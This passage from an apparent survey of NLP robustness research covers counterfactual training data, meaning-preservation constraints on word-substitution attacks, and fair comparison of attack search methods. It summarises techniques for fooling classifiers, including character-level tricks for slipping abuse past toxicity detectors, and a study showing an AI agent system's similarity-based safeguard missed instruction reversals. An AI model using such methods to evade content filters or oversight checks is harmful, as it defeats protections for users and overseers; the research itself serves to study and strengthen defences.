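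To test this on real data, they trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI examples and 700 edits of a single type. The baseline was trained on a similar number of ordinary SNLI examples. The columns give percent accuracy on different types of edit, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Number words changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
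| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Joshi and He found that training on one type of edit improved accuracy on that type but lowered it on others. The negation test has only 80 examples, but accuracy on it fell by 14 points, several times the variation between runs. When they included more types of edit and kept the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose.

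The benefit also depended on the amount of data and the model. On MNLI, training on edited examples worked better than training on ordinary ones only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. With the full edited set, BERT scored 60.2%, compared with 59.7% for the real-data baseline, but RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0%, compared with 73.8% for its baseline.

The crowd workers' edits also strengthened a spurious pattern in SNLI, where a hypothesis with "no" or "not" was already likely to contradict its premise. On MNLI examples with a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% with the edits and 63.3% without them.

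Edits that change more of the text may avoid some of these problems. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make larger and more varied changes to reviews. In some settings, the resulting training data worked better than the crowd workers' edits.

### Equal annotation cost

An edited example that teaches a model no more than a new one could still be worth having if it is cheaper. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) tested this on BoolQ. Crowd workers changed a few words of a question to reverse its answer, and were encouraged to keep editing until a RoBERTa model was unsure. Other workers then answered the new questions, and the researchers kept those with an agreed answer.

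Let *r* be the cost of an edited question divided by the cost of a new one. A cluster of *c* questions, made up of one original and its edits, costs 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*, so a budget *b* buys *C* clusters, where

*b* = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*) × *C*

Suppose a new question costs 1 unit and a researcher has a budget of 1,500 units, enough for 1,500 new questions. If an edit costs a third as much as a new question, a cluster of one new question and three edits costs 2 units, so the researcher can buy 750 clusters, or 3,000 questions. If an edit costs as much as a new question, the researcher can buy only 375 clusters, or 1,500 questions.

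At a cost ratio of about a third, RoBERTa trained on clusters did about 10% better on the experts' contrast set for BoolQ and 5% better on yes/no questions from another dataset, MultiRC. The MultiRC test has only 260 questions, so a 5-point gain there is 13 more correct answers. At a ratio of 1, the number of edits per cluster made no difference on two of the three test sets. Khashabi and colleagues conclude that edits are worth buying at ratios up to 0.6.

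The conclusion depends on the price of an edited question relative to a new one. The researchers paid $0.20 per edited question, but the $0.60 they used for a new one was a guess at the typical rate. Joshi and He cite a later finding that the two cost about the same per example, which would remove the advantage of editing.

The full datasets are nearly equal in size, with 9,727 training questions in the edited collection and 9,427 in BoolQ. Training on the edited collection gave higher accuracy on MultiRC (76.5% versus 70.3%), but lower accuracy on the contrast set (69.3% versus 71.1%) and on BoolQ itself (78.6% versus 86.1%). Training on both gave 76.4% on the contrast set.

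### Edits written by language models

Labelling an edit takes less work than writing one. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences to write the edits. A user can specify the type of change, such as negation, and mark where it should go. From "It is great for kids", the program can produce "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one". Crowd workers then labelled the results, which was essential because 40% to 63% of the edits, depending on the task, left the correct answer unchanged.

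The edits that did change the answer were about as hard for models as expert-written ones. The best sentiment model scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.9% on the edits, and the best entailment model scored 91.6% and 72.3%.

Wu and colleagues compared training sets that included Polyjuice edits with real-data sets of the same size. Replacing 2,000 of 6,000 sentiment examples with edits raised RoBERTa's accuracy on one set of Twitter posts from 84.8% to 86.4%, but made no significant difference on Yelp or the original test set. For entailment, where edits made up about 7% of the training data, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 57.5% on a set of difficult diagnostic examples and was unchanged on MNLI. The researchers targeted particular words, such as prepositions, in the entailment edits because randomly chosen edits had shown no clear advantage in a pilot.

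The small share of edits may explain why Polyjuice did better than the crowd workers' entailment data, in which four out of five examples were edits. Polyjuice's benefit disappeared when there were too many edits relative to originals. Joshi and He similarly found that training on inserted words no longer reduced accuracy on negation when edits made up only 10% of 7,000 examples.

After quality checks, labelling an entailment edit took about 36 seconds of a worker's time, compared with roughly two minutes to write one by hand.

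LLMs can now write the edits from a prompt, and researchers often use a model to label the edited texts too. Wang and colleagues tested this labelling with five LLMs as editors and 15 models as judges. They measured the label flip rate, the share of edits that change the correct answer, and compared the judges' figures with those from 90 people. Even the best judges differed from people by an average of 23 points. People decided that every sampled entailment edit had changed the answer, but the judges put the rate between 38% and 86%. On film reviews, most judges instead counted too many changes. The human labels are also imperfect, since annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The most reliable judges were from a different model family than the editor and had not been fine-tuned on the dataset.

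Recent training results are harder to interpret because the baseline is often the original data alone. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that adding LLM-written edits raised ordinary accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4% and the score on counterfactual test pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%. Edits made from a word list raised the counterfactual score only to 64.1%, so the quality of the edits appears to matter. But the paper has no baseline with extra real examples, so it doesn't show that edits help more than additional ordinary data would. *iFlip* (2026), in which an LLM revises its edits after feedback, has the same limitation. *CORE* (2022) used a stricter baseline that adds the same number of genuine examples.

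The benefit also varies by task and language. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), training on LLM-written edits generally improved topic classifiers' results on human-written counterfactuals. For entailment, it worsened results in English but improved them in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Most of this research trains small classifiers, and *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that few researchers have used counterfactuals to fine-tune LLMs.

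## Checking that a perturbed text keeps its meaning

The edits in the previous section change the correct answer on purpose, but attacks often change it by accident. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler turned a film's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. Most readers would also call the new text negative, but the change still counted as a successful attack.

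Perturbed texts whose correct answer has changed inflate the attack success rate. Suppose an attack flips the model's answer on 60 of 90 reviews, but for 20 of those 60 the new answer is correct because the review's meaning changed. The reported success rate is 67%, but the model made only 40 errors, a rate of 44%. This corrected rate may be too low, because the attack stopped at the first text that flipped each answer and might have found a valid one if it had continued. Checking each candidate during the search avoids this problem, but the check then has to be automatic.

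### Four constraints

Morris and colleagues define a successful attack text as one that fools the model and satisfies constraints of up to four kinds. They illustrate each kind with an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Version that breaks it | Human test | Automatic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | Judges rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserve the meaning, and the average must reach 4 ("agree") | Similarity between the vectors of the two sentences or of the swapped words |
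| Grammar | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | Judges see both texts and report new errors | A grammar checker |
| Overlap | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | Not needed | Number of changed characters, or a word-overlap score such as BLEU |
| Non-suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | Judges sort a mix of real and altered texts | A classifier trained to do the same |

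An attack's purpose determines which constraints it needs. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar. People who download an illegally copied PDF may know that somebody has altered it and not care.

Preserving a text's meaning usually preserves its label, but not always. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. It is more common for the meaning to change while the label stays the same. For example, a positive review can be changed to describe a different film and still be positive.

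The wording of the question put to human judges also matters. Earlier studies often asked how "similar" two texts were, but Morris and colleagues found that people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when their meanings differ.

### TextFooler with stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT and the genetic attack against a recurrent network. For each attack and dataset, ten crowd workers rated how well each of 100 perturbed texts that had fooled the model preserved the original meaning. The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, where 3 means "not sure".

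LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, found that 50% of the texts altered by TextFooler and 32% of those altered by the genetic attack had more errors than the originals. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Judges shown a mix of real and altered film-review sentences identified 69.2% of them correctly as real or altered, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then looked for thresholds that matched people's judgements. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They used the answers to choose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9. They give TextFooler's minimum as 0.5, while Jin and colleagues' paper gives it as 0.7.

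For whole sentences, people rated 100 generated texts at each of five similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, they agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. This threshold applies to a version of BERT tuned to measure similarity, and other sentence encoders would need their own.

Their stricter version of TextFooler uses both thresholds and rejects any edit in which LanguageTool finds a new error. They also removed one constraint at a time to measure the effect of each. The table shows success rates against BERT, in percent.

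| Constraints | IMDB | Yelp | Film-review sentences | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| All three stricter constraints | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Without the grammar check | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Without the sentence threshold | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| Without the word threshold | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |

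The word threshold had by far the largest effect, and the grammar check had almost none. Text quality also improved. The average meaning rating rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB and from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp, where it was still just short of the required 4. Judges could now sort only 58.8% of the film-review sentences correctly.

Strict thresholds reject good edits along with bad ones, so the low success rates don't prove that 86% of IMDB reviews have no valid harmful edit. On ten randomly chosen film-review sentences, TextFooler succeeded nine times and the stricter version once. One of the eight lost successes changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", which reverses the praise. Another changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept.

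### Two searches under the same constraints

The published success rates of TextFooler and the genetic attack do not show which search method is better, because the attacks also used different constraints. On entailment, TextFooler's success rate was 94.5% (see the table above), while Alzantot and colleagues reported 70% for the genetic attack. But the genetic attack required a word similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for TextFooler. Morris and colleagues therefore ran both searches on the same 1,000 film-review sentences under the same constraints.

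| Constraints | TextFooler's search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Stricter | 10.6% | 12.0% |

The genetic search did slightly better in both cases, so TextFooler's apparent lead came from its looser constraints. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by at least 80 points, while changing the search moved it by less than four. However, under the stricter constraints, the genetic search made an average of 4,432 queries per text, compared with 27 for TextFooler's search.

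### Whether people still give the same label

For classification, a perturbed text only has to keep its original label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested this with 378 participants and nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones, so about 11 points of the 28% disagreement on altered texts would probably have occurred without any edits.

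The average hides large differences between attacks. The table covers the six attacks from earlier sections, except that a faster variant replaces the genetic attack.

| Attack | Given the original label | Suspected of being altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
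| Genetic (faster variant) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

Participants found BAE's texts less suspicious than most, but gave them the original label only slightly more often than chance. BERT's predictions can fit a sentence well and still reverse its meaning, so fluent text isn't necessarily valid. TextFooler's texts usually kept their label despite mediocre ratings for preserving meaning. A researcher who cares only about the label would therefore accept many texts that fail Morris and colleagues' test.

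The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether participants gave the original label, although they found texts with more changes more suspicious. Limiting the number of changed words is therefore a poor substitute for checking the label. All the texts were sentiment examples of at most 50 words, and Dyrmishi and colleagues balanced light and heavy edits, so the percentages may not hold for an attack's normal output.

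In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could write better attacks. They asked 43 crowd workers to fool a RoBERTa classifier by replacing individual words in IMDB reviews while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. Workers saw the classifier's new prediction after every change. Other people then rated the sentiment of the results, and the researchers ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews.

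| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Successful texts that kept their sentiment | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| Genetic (faster variant) | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

The query counts cover only successful texts that kept their sentiment. People needed very few queries, but their count leaves out the queries the interface used to show them which words mattered most to the classifier. Their texts were about as natural as the programs' but much more likely to change the sentiment.

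TextFooler's 93% suggests that most of its successes on full-length reviews are real classification errors. In one review, it changed "dullest" to "neatest" where the writer called the film one of the dullest they had seen. This reversed the phrase's meaning, but people still rated the whole review as very negative. Reviewers repeat their verdict in several places in longer reviews, which may also explain why BAE did much better here than in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study of short texts.

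### How much AdvGLUE discarded

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, used human checks to build AdvGLUE, a fixed robustness benchmark covering five standard language tasks. They generated texts with a range of attacks and filtered them automatically. A text had to fool three different models, and a word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining text, and the researchers kept it only if at least four chose the original label.

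About 90% of the generated texts failed somewhere in this process. Automatic filtering removed 60% to 80% of the texts, mostly because they didn't fool all three models or changed too many words. Of the rest, 30% to 40% failed because annotators disagreed, and 20% to 30% because the label had changed. Human checks thus rejected at least half of the texts that reached them, which is a serious failure rate. The paper's abstract attributes the 90% to changed meanings and confused annotators, but that figure includes the texts removed by automatic filtering, so it isn't evidence that 90% of attack texts are invalid.

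After filtering, no attack had a success rate above 11% on any task. These rates underestimate the rate of valid attacks, since a text that fooled only one model could still be valid. TextBugger, which misspells words, did best overall, with the highest filtered success rates and the highest agreement between annotators.

### What automatic checks miss

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news texts. Only 20.2% of the replacements were WordNet synonyms for the sense used in the text, while 75.4% were synonyms for another sense of the word, as when "workers" replaces "actors".

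Other sources offered even fewer synonyms. On average, only 0.22 of a word's 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings were synonyms in the right sense. WordNet is a strict standard, because a word it doesn't list as a synonym can still suit a particular sentence. But the low counts show that preserving meaning depends almost entirely on the constraints.

Chiang and Lee found that similarity thresholds let many bad replacements through and that LanguageTool missed most wrong verb forms. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants reported new errors in 40.6% of altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. LanguageTool found no new errors in the texts altered by Morris and colleagues' stricter attack, but it may have missed some.

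Negation is a particular problem for sentence similarity. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that similarity scores mainly reflect topic. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about funding gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. Even the 0.98 threshold might accept the negation and reject the harmless edit, although that threshold was designed for a different encoder.

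Frias (2026) explains in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that reversing an instruction often takes one word, while rephrasing it faithfully can replace nearly all of them. A score that mostly tracks wording will therefore rate the reversal as closer to the original. Frias tested an AI agent system's safeguard that should raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction's similarity to the original falls below 0.60. It missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

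A higher threshold would not have solved the problem, because the harmful edits scored between 0.83 and nearly 1, while 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. Even the best thresholds had a balanced accuracy of only 0.57 on one set of test texts and 0.55 on the other, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Encoders do capture some of the difference in meaning. Frias also compared reversals with paraphrases that shared as many words with the original as the reversals did. With the two strongest encoders, a random paraphrase had a 0.79 to 0.90 probability of scoring higher than a random reversal, although each test used only ten pairs of each kind. Similarity scores may therefore be more useful for choosing between two single-word swaps than for comparing a swap with a full paraphrase. A high threshold on LLM paraphrases would favour those that change the text least.

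### Language models as judges

Researchers now often ask an LLM whether two texts mean the same thing. They usually measure its agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged 150 pairs of texts. Its kappa was 0.68 with one human annotator and 0.64 with another. The two annotators' kappa with each other was 0.63, so the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Romanou and colleagues report 0.68 for GPT-4o, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

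Kappa doesn't show whether a judge accepts too many pairs or too few. *SECA* (2025) reports that its LLM checker accepted every pair that the human annotators accepted. But one annotator rejected 23% of the pairs the checker accepted, and the other 32%. A judge that accepts too many pairs lets invalid texts into a test and makes the target model look less robust than it is.

A fine-tuned classifier may judge perturbed texts better than a general-purpose LLM. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) filtered 936,742 texts from attacks on toxicity classifiers. A text had to remain toxic to count as valid. Mistral 7B, a small LLM given five examples in its prompt, judged toxicity correctly 76% of the time. A RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on 3,200 human labels scored 94% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Accuracy and F1 aren't directly comparable, but the gap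 is large.

Zhu and colleagues kept only texts that both models classified as toxic, and also removed duplicates, ungrammatical texts and unnatural texts. This left 28% of the collection. The share that people confirmed as toxic rose from 88.5% to 94.2%, so about one text in 17 was still invalid. Each figure comes from a sample of 200 texts, so the improvement is barely larger than chance would explain.

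### Attackers who don't need fluent text

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues that many of these constraints have little to do with real attacks. Someone posting abuse wants to get past the filter and still have readers understand the insult, so the post can look altered as long as its meaning is clear. The paper therefore ranks preserving the harmful meaning, fooling the detector and using few queries above fluency and small edits.

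Their own attack, ROCKET, imitates what ordinary users do. It adds harmless words such as "peace" to the text, then inserts spaces or symbols into words and drops, swaps or replaces letters. It needs only the detector's decision, not its probabilities. On a dataset of hateful tweets, ROCKET succeeded 72.4% of the time with an average of 19 queries, compared with 10.4% and 78 queries for TextFooler. More elaborate attacks sometimes did better. On a dataset of product reviews, BERT-Attack succeeded 43.0% of the time, compared with 38.7% for ROCKET.

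Under this objection, a perturbed text doesn't have to be grammatical or look unsuspicious, but it still has to keep its meaning. In one example from Chen and colleagues, PWWS softened the crude words in a post to "bally" and "breast" and changed "toaster" to "wassailer", which left the sentence hard to understand and barely offensive. They also accept that fluency matters for some attacks, since spam and fake news work better when they look natural.

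## Comparing attack methods on equal terms

An attack can look better than another just because its constraints are looser, as Morris and colleagues showed by swapping search methods. To show that one search method beats another, researchers have to use the same target model, inputs, substitute words, constraints, query budget and rule for counting successes for both. Yoo and colleagues found that papers proposing a new search method had often also changed the search space, so they tested ten search methods in three fixed search spaces.

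### Ten searches in three search spaces

The targets were BERT and a recurrent network. The inputs were 1,000 Yelp reviews, 500 film-review sentences and 1,000 SNLI pairs. Each search space combined a source of substitutes with a measure of similarity to the original:

- The embedding space used counter-fitted embeddings. It required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the swapped words, and the same between the two texts on BERTScore, which matches the vectors that BERT gives their words.
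- The WordNet space required a similarity of 0.9 on the Universal Sentence Encoder.
- The HowNet space required a BERTScore of 0.9.

In all three spaces, a replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and no word could change twice. The embedding space is the strictest. The other two have no threshold for word similarity, because the researchers assumed that substitutes from a curated dictionary would be close enough in meaning.

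In the original genetic and particle-swarm programs, combining two altered texts could produce a text that broke the constraints. The new versions check the combined text against the constraints.

The table gives success rates against BERT on Yelp, with no limit on queries. The average number of queries per successful attack is in brackets.

| Search | Embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
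| Random word order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3% (259) | 58.2% (395) | 95.1% (1,300) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

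The search space affects success rates more than the search method does. Moving deletion ranking from the embedding space to the HowNet space raised its success rate by 58 points. Within the embedding space, the best and worst search methods were 17 points apart, although the best used over 300 times as many queries. A paper that tested deletion ranking with HowNet and particle swarm with embeddings would report success rates of 91.9% and 47.2% and wrongly conclude that deletion ranking is the better search method, even though particle swarm had the highest success rate in every column.

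The higher rates in the HowNet column don't make it the better space, since its looser substitutes are more likely to change the meaning.

Success rates also depend on the target model and the inputs. In the embedding space, random word order succeeded on 47.4% of Yelp reviews against the recurrent network, a slightly higher rate than particle swarm achieved against BERT. Deletion ranking succeeded half as often on film-review sentences (17.0%) as on Yelp reviews, which are longer and give an attack more words to change.

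### Trying the words in random order

The random-order baseline attacks words in random order, so it skips the queries that deletion ranking uses to find the important words. It still tries every allowed substitute for a word and keeps the most harmful one. The next table shows how many percentage points deletion ranking added to the baseline's success rate against BERT.

| Search space | Yelp | Film-review sentences | SNLI |
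|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 3.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| WordNet | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| HowNet | 19.6 | 4.8 | 2.2 |

In five of the nine comparisons, the difference was less than one point. The clear exception is HowNet on long reviews, where a random-order search may reach the similarity limit through useless changes before it gets to the words that affect the prediction.

Ranking words by importance can also reduce how many words an attack changes, which success rates don't show. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) estimated each word's importance partly from a separate model and partly by querying one substitute from each group of similar ones. On IMDB reviews, this ranking raised the success rate against BERT from 90.5% with random order to 96.4%, and reduced the share of words changed from 13.3% to 7.5%. The ranked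 attack used more queries, averaging 563 compared with 508 for random order. The reduction in words changed fits Jin and colleagues' earlier result, in which random word choice did far worse than the full attack when limited to the same number of word changes.

A random baseline can also show how much of a new method's lead comes from its main idea. *PivotAttack* reports a 16.8% success rate on Yelp against a recurrent network with 100 queries. When random words replaced the chosen pivots, the rate fell to 13.7%, which still beat six of the seven rival attacks. Much of the lead over those six therefore came from parts of the program other than the choice of pivots.

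### Success at each query budget

A single success rate does not show how quickly an attack works, so it is better to plot the share of inputs the attack has broken within each query budget. For most attacks, researchers can draw the whole curve from one long run by recording the query at which the attack broke each input. *PivotAttack* needs a separate run for each budget because it divides the budget between its stages in advance.

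Yoo and colleagues plotted these curves up to 20,000 queries for Yelp and 3,000 for the shorter texts. On Yelp and the film-review sentences, word ranking led after relatively few queries, but greedy and beam search eventually overtook it. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm lagged, even though particle swarm had the highest success rate on Yelp without a query limit. At the smallest budgets, random order beat deletion ranking, which uses about 150 queries on a 150-word review before making its first edit.

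*LBA* gives exact figures for two attacks whose curves cross. Both attacks rank words by importance, but TextBugger can also misspell them. The table shows their success rates against BERT.

| Dataset | Query budget | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 50 | 32.6% | 13.7% |
| Film-review sentences | 100 | 58.9% | 51.9% |
| Film-review sentences | 150 | 63.3% | 73.2% |
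| Yelp | 200 | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| Yelp | 400 | 63.2% | 63.0% |
| Yelp | 600 | 76.4% | 80.1% |

TextBugger appears stronger than TextFooler in a test at only the smallest query budget, but weaker in a test at only the largest. Removing the limit can also hide a difference between attacks. With unlimited queries, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences to 9.5% and BufferSearch lowered it to 10.5%. When Lv and colleagues imposed a small budget, BufferSearch successfully attacked several times as many texts as TextFooler did.

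The query budget also has to suit the length of the text. *PivotAttack* allows 100 queries for Yelp reviews that average 133 words, too few to test each word once. The best attack in that comparison succeeded against BERT only 9.7% of the time.

### Whether simple heuristics are enough

In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) adapted an image-classifier attack that estimates gradients from queries to work on text. It barely improved on existing text attacks, so they tried much simpler methods. One goes through the words in random order, tests one random substitute for each with a single query, and keeps the substitute if it makes the correct label less likely. A second repeats this until the predicted label changes or the queries run out. Another always picks the least similar substitute that the constraints allow.

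They attacked BERT under Yoo and colleagues' embedding constraints, under looser ones with both thresholds at 0.7, and with no constraints beyond a list of 50 neighbours per word. These are the success rates on film-review sentences, again with average queries in brackets:

| Search | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.7 | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, width 8 | 21.8% (175) | 90.2% (933) | 100% (2,504) |
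| Ranking by deletion | 17.0% (30) | 78.8% (68) | 99.8% (148) |
| Random substitutes, repeated | 17.3% (15) | 63.9% (18) | 98.7% (16) |
| Least similar substitute | 12.3% (5) | 36.1% (8) | 78.3% (11) |
| Random substitutes, one pass | 11.5% (5) | 33.6% (9) | 68.3% (12) |

At the 0.9 threshold, repeated random substitution did as well as deletion ranking while using half as many queries, because there are very few substitutes to search. The average word in the embeddings has only 0.72 neighbours that similar, and words with at least one have 2.63 on average. The other constraints remove some of these. Berger and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks can't distinguish good searches from poor ones, because the models break too easily and the constraints are too strict.

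The paper's title overstates its results. At the 0.7 threshold, beam search beat repeated random substitution by 26 points on film-review sentences, but by only 6 on SNLI. Search matters most when there are enough substitutes to choose from but not so many that nearly any choice works. Repeated random substitution also had an unfair advantage because it could change the same word more than once. Without constraints, it changed 37.5% of the words in its successful texts, compared with 8.9% for beam search.

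Lv and colleagues later tested repeated random substitution on full-length IMDB reviews. Random substitution lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 62.8%, while BufferSearch lowered it to 11.7%. But BufferSearch used an average of 502 queries and random substitution used 125, so part of the gap may come from the extra queries.

Stronger evidence that search matters comes from Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*. Their attack uses Bayesian optimisation: after each batch of queries, it updates a statistical model of how each word position affects the prediction, then uses the model to choose the next texts to try. They compared it with each older attack separately, using that attack's own substitutes, constraints and budget. These are the results for BERT on AG's News:

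| Rival and its substitutes | Rival's success (queries) | Bayesian attack's success (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS, WordNet | 57.1% (367) | 77.4% (217) |
| TextFooler, embeddings | 84.7% (346) | 96.0% (154) |
| Particle swarm, HowNet | 67.2% (65,860) | 70.8% (5,176) |

The Bayesian attack beat its rival in every comparison while using fewer queries, so differences in search space can't explain its lead. Its success rate ranged from 70.8% to 96.0% depending on which method's search space it used. Maheshwary and colleagues also tested their attack in each rival's search space. Its success rate against BERT on IMDB reviews ranged from 71.1% with the genetic attack's constraints to 98.4% with TextFooler's.

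Some low-query attacks need resources that the query count leaves out. Maheshwary and colleagues' ranking needs an additional model trained on similar labelled data. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for edits that work on the target model. The trained attacker lowers accuracy on textual entailment to 2% within 20 queries. Training also takes queries, so a fair comparison has to count them or spread them over the number of texts attacked.

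### How unequal comparisons inflate a result

A looser filter lets more texts count as successes. Yoo and colleagues' most serious example is an attack that Huangzhao Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. Zhang's team claimed that it beat the genetic attack, but it had none of that attack's constraints on meaning.

The same problem makes recent papers hard to compare. The hard-label attack LeapAttack had a success rate of 93.6% in *LBA* and 37.6% in *PivotAttack*, though both papers tested it against BERT on film-review sentences with 100 queries. *PivotAttack* limits the share of words an attack may change. LeapAttack's successes changed an average of 5% of the words there and 17% in *LBA*. The two BERT classifiers also differed, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. In *LBA*, volunteers gave the original label to only 67.5% of a sample of LeapAttack's texts, so many of its successes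 were probably invalid.

Without a limit on queries, an attack can raise its success rate by making more of them. With HowNet substitutes, particle swarm and the Bayesian attack both made BERT misclassify every IMDB review it had originally classified correctly, but particle swarm averaged 113,343 queries and the Bayesian attack 352.

Easier inputs raise an attack's success rate without improving the attack. *PivotAttack* uses only SST-2 sentences of more than ten tokens, because very short ones are hard to attack within its limit on changed words. It reports that the average SST-2 text has eight tokens. It also excludes inputs that the LLMs refused to answer. The paper's ranking of attacks is still fair if every attack was tested on the same inputs, but its success rates aren't comparable with results on the full dataset.

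The inputs can also differ within a single experiment when researchers average only over successful attacks. An attack that breaks only easy texts then looks efficient. In the AG's News test, PWWS changed 18.3% of the words in the texts it broke and the Bayesian attack changed 17.8%, a negligible difference. On the 262 texts that both attacks broke, PWWS changed 17.8% and the Bayesian attack changed 14.0%. The Bayesian attack looked worse in the first comparison because its average included harder texts.

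Changing the denominator changes the success rate even when the attack breaks the same texts. The Bayesian attack broke 363 of 500 news texts. Lee and colleagues divide this by the roughly 469 texts that BERT had classified correctly, which gives 77.4%. Dividing by all 500 gives 72.6%, or 78.8% if BERT's 31 original errors also count as successes.

Counting examples that the target model already got wrong inflates an attack's success rate, and the effect is much larger when the model is weak. *PivotAttack* defines success rate as the proportion of examples successfully misclassified, but it is unclear whether this includes examples the model got wrong before the attack. Gemma 3, a small LLM from Google, sorted only 19.6% of Yahoo Answers questions into the right topic before any attack, and the paper reports success rates of 82.8% to 88.7% for its eight attacks. If these rates include the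 80.4% of questions that Gemma already got wrong, the best attack broke about 42% of the correct answers and the worst about 12%. Every rate in the paper is higher than the target's original error rate, which is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it.

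## Comparing augmentation methods against strong baselines

Adding altered examples to a training set changes how long a model trains as well as what it trains on. If a researcher trains a classifier on 100 labelled reviews for 5 epochs (passes through the training set), the model processes 500 examples. If the researcher then adds ten altered versions of each review and again trains for 5 epochs, the training set has 1,100 reviews and the model processes 5,500 examples. If training updates the model's parameters after every ten examples, the number of updates rises from 50 to 550. Any improvement in clean accuracy could come from the new wording or from eleven times as much training.

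Four controls help to separate these explanations:

| Control | In this example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | 100 originals, trained for as long as works best | Whether the original model had too little training or poor settings |
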